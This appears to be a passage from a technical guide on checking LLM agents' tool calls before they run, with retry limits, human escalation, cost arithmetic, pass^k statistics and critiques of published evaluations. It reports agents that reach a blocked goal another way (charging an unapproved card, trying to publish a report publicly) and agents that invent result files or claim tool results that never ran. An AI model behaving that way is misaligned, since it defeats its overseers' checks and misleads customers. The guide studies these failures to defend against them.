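            attempt = (call.name, tidy(call.arguments), problem.code)
            stuck = stuck or attempt in rejected
            rejected.add(attempt)

    in_a_row += 1
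    total += 1
    if stuck or in_a_row == 3 or total == 20:
        return ask_person(conversation, problems)
```

A model can request several calls in one reply, and each needs its own result. If the agent asks to book a new seat and cancel the old one, and the check rejects only the booking, running the cancellation would leave the customer without a flight, so the loop holds back the whole batch. Serjbory's component does the same and marks the valid calls "not executed" so that the model can send a corrected batch. A developer could make an exception for searches, which rarely do harm on their own.

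Each new call goes through every check again, because a model that corrects the date of a flight may also change the cabin. Each check should use the latest conversation. If it blocked a booking because the agent hadn't looked up the profile, the same call may be correct after the lookup.

The loop ends early if the model repeats a call and it fails for the same reason, since another explanation is unlikely to help. The `tidy` function puts the arguments into a standard order and format, so trivial differences don't hide a repeated call. This check wouldn't catch a model that sends `gift_card_1001` and then `gift_card_1002`, but the limit on consecutive rejections would end the loop in that case.

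According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The first limit catches an agent that keeps trying the same thing. The second catches one that alternates between blocked actions and harmless ones, which reset the first counter. Anthropic measured a 0.4% rate of false blocks on ordinary calls, so a session would need about 5,000 harmless calls to reach twenty false blocks.

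What happens when the retries run out matters as much as how many are allowed. Serjbory's component lets the invalid call through by default, but it can raise an error instead. Letting the call through may be acceptable for a search, where the tool will reject a malformed call anyway. A booking call that still fails the check should go to a person, along with the customer's request, the attempted calls and the reasons for blocking them. If the check itself crashes or times out, the middleware should rerun the check without asking the model for a new call or using up a retry.

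### How many retries are worthwhile

Every retry is another chance to get the call right, but also another chance for a wrong call to slip past the check. Suppose the airline's check has correctly blocked a booking and the following assumptions hold:

- The first retry is right 85% of the time, the second 60% and the third 30%, because the easy mistakes disappear first.
- The check accepts every correct call and catches 80% of wrong ones.
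- Each attempt costs $0.03, an employee's help costs $3, and a wrong booking costs $60.

The first retry is then wrong 15% of the time. The check misses a fifth of those errors, or 3% of all cases, and catches the other 12%, which go to an employee:

```
expected cost = $0.03 + 0.03 × $60 + 0.12 × $3 = $2.19
```

| Retries allowed | Expected cost | Cases that go to an employee | Wrong bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
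| 0 | $3.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | $2.19 | 12% | 3.0% |
| 2 | $2.52 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 3 | $2.80 | 2.2% | 4.5% |

Under these assumptions, allowing one retry costs the least, and another attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 79% chance of being right. If a wrong call cost $5 instead of $60, all three retries would be worthwhile, so a system should have a separate retry budget for each kind of tool. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Gecko, most of the gain also came from the first retry.

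The example probably makes later retries look better than they are. Each rejection gives the model more information about what the check tests, which may help it write a wrong call that passes. The example also leaves out false rejections, where the first call was right and any change may make it worse.

### What can go wrong after a rejection

Huang and colleagues found that models that failed to recognize an error tended to repeat the same call more than three times. In Woo and colleagues' tests, a data service denied the coding agent Qwen Code access because it lacked permission. Running on Qwen3-8B, the agent still sent an average of 7.7 requests, but it sent only one when a note explained that retrying wouldn't help.

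A false rejection can make the agent abandon a correct plan. For example, if a shortened history leads the judge to reject `gift_card_4417`, the agent may switch to `credit_card_2210`, which is still visible. The new call is wrong but looks better supported. Some models give up a correct step easily. Huang and colleagues found that weaker models often labeled a correct previous step as an error even when nobody had criticized it.

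The message can reduce this risk by including an instruction to repeat the lookup before resending the same value, which puts the evidence back in front of the agent. If the agent then sends the identical call and the check rejects it again, the check may be wrong, which is another reason to involve a person at that point.

An agent whose call is blocked may try to reach the same end another way. After the airline's rule blocks the gift card, the agent might charge the credit card to complete the booking. The card is genuine and the rule allows it, but the customer never agreed to use it. The error message should tell the agent to ask the customer before using another payment method, and the semantic check should compare the new call with the original request.

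Anthropic describes a more serious case from its own use of Claude Code. The agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. An ordinary failure prompted this workaround, but a rejected tool call could do the same.

*Claiming success when nothing ran.* In the Qwen Code tests, the agent had to fetch data and write a result file. When the service refused access, any result file the agent wrote was invented. Without the explanatory note, it wrote one in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. With the note, it reported the access problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The difference is large, although there were only six tasks per model.

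Gurram's study, first published in April 2026 and since revised, tested 13 models for a related problem, reporting a tool's result when no call had run. This happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These figures are lower bounds, because the classifier missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

The main cause was the software around the model, which accepted a final answer written in the same reply as an action and never ran the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs with no tool call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling format. The rates therefore don't measure how often these models would invent results in a better-designed system. The failures show why the loop should never accept a claim of success in the same reply as the call that is supposed to achieve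 it.

The `check_claims` step at the end of the loop is a second safeguard. If the agent tells the customer it has booked a flight, the log should contain a successful `book_flight` call, and the confirmation code in the message should match the one in the call's result.

A cruder test can do more harm than good. Gurram tried withholding any answer containing a number that wasn't in any tool result. With GPT-4o mini, only 24% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, partly because list numbering and parts of dates also triggered the rule. The airline's application can avoid relying on the model's wording by displaying the confirmation directly from the booking server's result.

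## Whether checking improves reliability, and how to test it

A check can catch wrong calls, and the model can correct them, but the agent may still not complete more tasks. It may fail later for another reason, or the check may reject a correct call and disrupt a run that was going well. SPARC's detection rates therefore don't show how much it helps an agent. Measuring that requires running the same tasks with and without the check.

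### What pass^k measures

An agent that completes half its tasks may complete the same half every time, or it may have a 50% chance of completing each task. These cases can be distinguished with *pass^k*, the estimated chance that the agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent attempts. The first agent's pass^4 is 50%, and the second's is about 6%.

To estimate it, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*:

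```
pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the *c* successful ones, and it is zero if *c* is smaller than *k*. Suppose a task succeeds in three of four attempts. The four attempts form six possible pairs, and both attempts succeeded in three of them, so the task contributes 50% to pass^2. Squaring its 75% success rate would give 56%, and squaring overestimates pass^2 on average.

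As *k* grows, pass^k can only fall or stay level, while pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, can only rise or stay level. ALTK's documentation describes SPARC's higher pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4 scores as better performance when agents have "multiple attempts to solve tasks", but that is what pass@k measures. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines pass^k as the share of tasks completed within *k* rounds of interaction. Its reported scores fall as *k* rises, which would be impossible under that definition. An airline should care about pass^k, because it can't charge a customer's card repeatedly and keep only the best attempt.

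### SPARC's test on airline tasks

ALTK ran SPARC before every tool call on τ-bench's airline tasks, with the schema check and the `FAST_TRACK` setting. When SPARC rejected a call, the agent received the feedback and tried again. Wright and colleagues describe the GPT-4o result as "self-reflection", so GPT-4o judged its own calls. ALTK also tested Mistral Large, with limits of 35 and 60 steps, but doesn't name the judge.

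The published scores fit 50 tasks with four attempts each so exactly that we can work out how many tasks succeeded zero, one, two, three or four times. In this table, the first number is without SPARC and the second is with it.

| Agent | Judge | pass^1 | pass^4 | Successful runs of 200 | Tasks with four successes | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.47, 0.485 | 0.26, 0.30 | 94, 97 | 13, 15 | 34, 35 |
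| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 0.175, 0.185 | 0.02, 0.08 | 35, 37 | 1, 4 | 17, 18 |
| Mistral Large, 35 steps | Not stated | 0.08, 0.10 | 0, 0 | 16, 20 | 0, 0 | 12, 12 |
| Mistral Large, 60 steps | Not stated | 0.12, 0.13 | 0, 0.04 | 24, 26 | 0, 2 | 15, 13 |

The last column counts the tasks solved at least once in four tries (pass@4), and it totals 78 both with and without SPARC. The test therefore gives no evidence that SPARC helps an agent that can try a task several times and needs only one success.

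ALTK reports the rise in GPT-4o mini's pass^4 as "+300%". The percentage is large because the starting point was a single task. The counts also show how small the change was:

```
Tasks with 3 successes = (pass^3 × 50 - tasks with 4 successes) × 4

Without SPARC: (0.040 × 50 - 1) × 4 = 4
With SPARC:    (0.085 × 50 - 4) × 4 = 1
```

The number of tasks that succeeded in at least three of four runs was five both with and without SPARC. The number that succeeded in all four runs rose from one without SPARC to four with it.

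Chance could easily produce changes of this size. The most favorable possibility for SPARC is that only three tasks changed and all of them improved. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. For GPT-4o's gain of two tasks, the same calculation gives one half.

The same holds for single attempts. GPT-4o gained 1.5 points, with a 95% interval of about -5 to +8, estimated from how much its results varied between attempts at the same task. Success rose in all four rows, which is mildly encouraging, but the average gain is only 1.4 points, with an interval of roughly -1.5 to +4.2.

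Wright and colleagues conclude that "gains grow with k" and that SPARC helps most when a run nearly succeeds. They may be right, but the evidence for GPT-4o at *k* = 4 amounts to two tasks. The models date from 2024, and τ-bench's original airline set includes 24 tasks with known problems.

### Tests on newer models

The most informative test from 2026 is *LEANGUARD*'s test of its Lean rule check. The researchers ran five Qwen models on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, once per task in each of three conditions. In the first, every call ran. In the second, the check blocked each forbidden call and returned only a message that the call had not run. In the third, the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

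| Agent | No check | Block without reasons | Block with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Blocking calls without giving reasons lowered success by 3.8 points, more than chance would plausibly explain (p = 0.007). With reasons, the loss was 1.8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.21). The 2.0-point difference between the two could also be chance (p = 0.13). Reasons had a clearer effect on what agents did next. With reasons, agents sent the same call and were denied again after 22% of denials, down from 30% without them. They later met the missing requirement and completed the action for 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%.

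The loss came from the retail tasks, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in the condition with reasons. Airline and telecom tasks each gained about 2.5 percentage points. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls across the two checked conditions, which probably accounts for some of the loss.

In return, the check prevented forbidden changes. Agents made at least 33 without it, in 28 of 1,390 runs, and none with it. Zero was guaranteed, though, because the same rules both blocked the calls and counted the violations. With two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent, agents completed 71.6% and 66.9% of the same tasks, and neither guard significantly changed the number of runs with a forbidden change.

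*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a more positive result from adding fixed-code checks to GPT-5.2 on τ²-bench's airline tasks. The success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% (p = 0.020). These rates are consistent with 153 and 179 successes in 250 runs (50 tasks with five attempts each). The paper calls this suggestive evidence and reports no replication.

Airline tasks may favor rule checks. The benchmark's tools carry out well-formed changes even when the policy forbids them, so blocking a call can turn a failure into a success. ToolGuard's gains also came from airline tasks, and only from those where the customer asked for something forbidden. A company whose booking server already enforces its rules should expect less improvement from these checks.

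The effect of checking also depends on which model does it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reran the same tasks with and without a language-model judge approving each action. Agents completed 25.4% of tasks without a judge, 24.3% with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 18.0% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge reduced successful attacks. In 389 paired attack tests, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. The larger judge had no clear effect, as 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. A builder who measured only attacks would have chosen the smaller judge, even though it reduced the number of completed tasks by more than a quarter.

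#### Why an accurate check can lower success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Its AUROC was 94%, so it could usually tell failing runs from successful ones. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or added a warning to the conversation. The system intervened after the action, so this was not strictly a pre-call check, but a false alarm can disrupt a good run in the same way.

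On a set of question-answering tasks, MiniMax-M2.1's success fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%, depending on the kind of intervention. GLM-4.7 stayed between 67% and 70%, compared with 70% without intervention. Vasudev and colleagues explain such differences with a simple formula:

```
change in success = p × r - (1 - p) × d
```

Here *p* is the share of tasks the agent fails without the check, *r* is the share of those failures that the check turns into successes, and *d* is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Suppose that for the airline's agent *p* is 30%, *r* is 10% and *d* is 5%. The check then adds 3 percentage points (10% of 30%) to the success rate and removes 3.5 (5% of 70%), so the rate falls by half a point. The same check would do worse with a better agent, because there would be fewer failures to fix and more successes to turn into failures.

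The policy check in *PolicyGuard* made Gemini 2.5 Pro less reliable on one airline task, which it completed in all four attempts without the check but in only one of four with it. The check rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the policy required a "yes" and the judge accepted only that exact word.

*r* and *d* are harder to measure than they seem because an agent's results also change by chance. In *LEANGUARD*, Qwen3.8-27B's results on 73 tasks differed between a run that gave reasons for blocked calls and a run that didn't. On 51 of those tasks, the check blocked nothing in either run, so neither the blocks nor the messages could have caused the difference. Anyone estimating *r* and *d* should therefore run the unchecked agent twice to see how many tasks change between success and failure by chance.

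### An experiment that separates the effects

Even a large gain in a test like SPARC's would leave its cause unclear, because the check stops a call, explains the problem, uses more computation and sometimes brings in a stronger model. Any one of these could help without the others.

Extra computation can improve results without any check. In SPARC's test, raising Mistral Large's limit from 35 steps to 60 increased its successful runs without a check from 16 to 24, a bigger change than SPARC made at either limit. In Jin and colleagues' test of their tool-calling system, allowing up to three new plans after a failed verification raised the average pass rate on the benchmark ToolBench from 47.6% to 75.1%. The new plans brought both feedback and extra attempts, so the test doesn't separate their effects, and the verification came after the tools had run.

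An experiment with four arms would separate most of these effects:

| Arm | What happens to a proposed call |
|---|---|
| No check | It runs |
| Generic block | The check can block it, and the agent learns only that the call did not run |
| Block with reasons | The same check can block it, and the agent also receives the evidence and a next step |
| Plain retries | The agent drafts the call several times from the same conversation, and the most common version runs |

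The plain-retry arm has no judge. The agent writes several drafts of a tool call, and the tester sets the number of drafts so that this arm costs as much per task as the arm in which the judge blocks calls and gives reasons, including the judge's tokens. The agent runs only one draft, because running them all to find the right one could, for example, book several flights.

Comparing the generic block with no check measures the effect of stopping suspicious calls and making the agent try again. Comparing the generic block with the block that gives reasons measures the effect of the explanation. If plain retries do as well as the block with reasons, the developer could get the same task success from retries alone, though they would not enforce any rule. *LEANGUARD* includes the first three arms but not plain retries.

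Evidence from theorem proving suggests that the missing arm could change the conclusion. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, had models write proofs that a program could check automatically. With four attempts per problem, Qwen3.6-27B solved 45 of 167 problems when it retried from scratch, 18 when it saw an earlier failed proof, and 40 when it also saw the error message for that proof. The error message clearly helped when the model saw its failed proof, but retrying from scratch did at least as well. A specialized prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved 34 of 137 problems when it retried from scratch and 12 when it saw the failed proof and its error.

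The result may not carry over to agents. Plain retries are unusually effective in theorem proving because a proof checker can immediately confirm a correct proof and failed attempts do no damage. An agent has no comparable test for whether a booking is what the customer wanted.

Li and Li also replaced the error message with one from a different problem. With the failed proof still shown, Qwen solved 26 or 27 problems instead of 40, which shows that the content of the message mattered. A tester could add a similar condition to a simulation by giving the agent the reason another call was rejected.

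The tester should use the agent's own model as the judge in the main experiment, so that the effect of checking isn't confused with the effect of a stronger model. The tester should then use a stronger judge to repeat the condition in which calls are blocked with reasons, and also run the stronger model on the tasks alone. In SPARC's test, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 18.5% of runs when GPT-4o checked every call, while GPT-4o succeeded in 47% without a check. A company paying for GPT-4o at every step would therefore get much better results by using it as the agent.

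Using more compute for the verifier may not improve reliability. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which studies verifiers that choose between an agent's possible actions, found that sampling five verdicts per comparison instead of one lowered success from 57.1% to 53.4%, while producing five times as much output.

The arms should otherwise be identical, with the same tasks, starting data, step limit and model version. Wang (2026) tested changes to tool interfaces this way in *Callability Is Not Operability*. Giving agents a way to verify the outcome after a call reduced false claims about the result by 27.8 points on average, but the benefit depended strongly on the model. Developers should therefore run the experiment on the model they plan to deploy.

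### Testing a check on one's own agent

A developer can begin without any risk to customers:

1. Run the check on real calls for a few weeks without enforcing it, and save each call with its context and verdict.
2. Have two people label a sample of calls as correct or wrong, without seeing the verdicts.
3. Count false rejections and missed errors separately for each tool.
4. Adjust the check, then test it on calls that played no part in the adjustment.
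5. Run complete tasks with and without the check in a test system, and compare task success, harmful actions, delay and cost.

A purely random sample would contain few wrong calls, so the labelers should take extra calls from those the check rejected. Suppose the airline's check assesses 10,000 calls:

| Verdict | All calls | Labeled | Wrong among those labeled | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
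| Rejected | 600 | 200 | 110 | 330 |
| Accepted | 9,400 | 400 | 4 | 94 |

The check caught an estimated 330 of 424 wrong calls (78%) and rejected 270 of 9,576 correct ones (2.8%). The catch rate is uncertain because it depends on only four observed misses. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the true rate could be from about 58% to 93%. Labeling more accepted bookings would narrow this range for the calls where errors do the most harm.

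The counts should have a separate category for cases where the judge gave no usable verdict. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested two review formats with Qwen3.5-9B on 80 permitted and 80 forbidden requests. Neither format let a forbidden request through, but one completed 71 of the permitted requests and the other only 10. The worse format stopped 58 of the forbidden requests only because it produced no usable verdict.

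Saved verdicts also let a developer compare thresholds without running the judge again. *AgentPolicyForge* did this with a guard that rated the severity of each call. When the guard blocked only calls with the highest rating, 19.6% of attacks succeeded and it interrupted 3.6% of harmless runs. Blocking every call rated at the second level or above cut successful attacks to 3.2% but raised interruptions of harmless runs to 14.6%.

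Every call goes ahead in the dry run, so it can't show how the agent would react to a rejection. The last step therefore needs whole tasks, with a simulated customer and a copy of the booking system. These should be tasks the agent completes only some of the time, unlike those in Sigdel and Baral's test, where no run succeeded.

#### What to compare

When measuring task success, the developer should look at which tasks changed as well as the total. If adding a check makes ten failing tasks pass and ten passing tasks fail, the average stays the same, but the ten new failures may share a cause, such as a rule that rejects ordinary ways of saying yes. People should also review some of the automatic scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that correctly told a customer that the remaining flights cost $708. The scorer failed it for not giving $1,628, a total that included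 reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

An LLM judge's quality rating is a poor substitute for measuring the outcome. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added checks on a coding agent's plans and finished code, along with searches of the existing code. These additions raised an LLM judge's average score from 3.51 to 3.66 out of 5, but in blind comparisons of results from six tasks, people preferred the version without them by 19 votes to 8, with 33 ties.

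A test should measure harmful actions independently of the check. *NOMOS* counts violations with handwritten rules that are separate from the rules it enforces. It includes only calls that change something, because thousands of harmless searches would otherwise make any violation rate look tiny.

The test should also include customers who push for something forbidden and then accept an allowed alternative. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes retail tasks of this kind. The simulated customer adapts to each refusal and, once persuasion has failed, asks for a permitted solution if one exists. The agent passes only if it refuses the forbidden action and completes the permitted one. The two defenses the researchers tested reduced failures by about 8% to 9% on average, but did not consistently improve a combined score for refusing attacks and serving honest customers.

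A check can be worth having even if it lowers task success. We assumed earlier that a wrong booking costs the airline $60 and an employee's help costs $3. At those rates, a check that prevents 20 wrong bookings per 1,000 tasks but sends 18 more tasks to an employee saves $1,200 and costs $54 in staff time, plus the price of the judge. The check also adds delay, which matters most in the slowest conversations, so the developer should compare the slowest 5% as well as the average, with and without the check.

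### How many runs the comparison needs

Small differences need very large tests. By the usual standard, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. When success is near 50%, this requires approximately:

```
runs per arm = 7.85 × 0.5 / difference²

1.5 points: 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.015² = about 17,400
5 points:   7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05²  = about 1,600
```

The 0.5 is the combined variance of one run from each arm. Using the same tasks in every arm reduces it, because some tasks are easy and others hard whether or not the check is on, and that variation cancels out. In SPARC's test of GPT-4o, attempts at the same task varied less than half as much as attempts across all tasks, with a combined variance of about 0.22. If the check's effect is similar from task to task, this gives:

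| Difference to detect | Runs per arm, different tasks | Runs per arm, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 17,400 | 7,600 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 1,900 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 690 |
| 10 points | 390 | 170 |

With 200 runs per arm, SPARC could reliably detect a difference of about 9 points, six times the gain it reported for GPT-4o. LEANGUARD had 1,390 runs per arm and could reliably detect a difference of about 4 points, assuming all five models varied between runs as much as the largest one. The 1.8-point loss it reported with reasons is smaller than that, so the loss may well be real even though it was not statistically significant.

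Vasudev and colleagues recommend trying an intervention on 50 tasks first. That is enough to notice a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's but, by the same arithmetic, too few to distinguish a check that gains three points from one that loses three.

Repeating a few tasks many times gives a precise answer about those tasks only. Several hundred different tasks, with one or two attempts each, give a better estimate of how the check will handle new requests. Estimating pass^4, however, takes at least four attempts per task. The four-arm experiment needs 2,760 runs at 690 per arm, and a stricter significance threshold to allow for three comparisons would add about a third.

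Rare harms need a separate sample-size calculation. Detecting a fall in harmful runs from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 runs per arm if the runs aren't paired. If the airline sees no wrong charges in 1,000 checked runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in every 1,000 customers.
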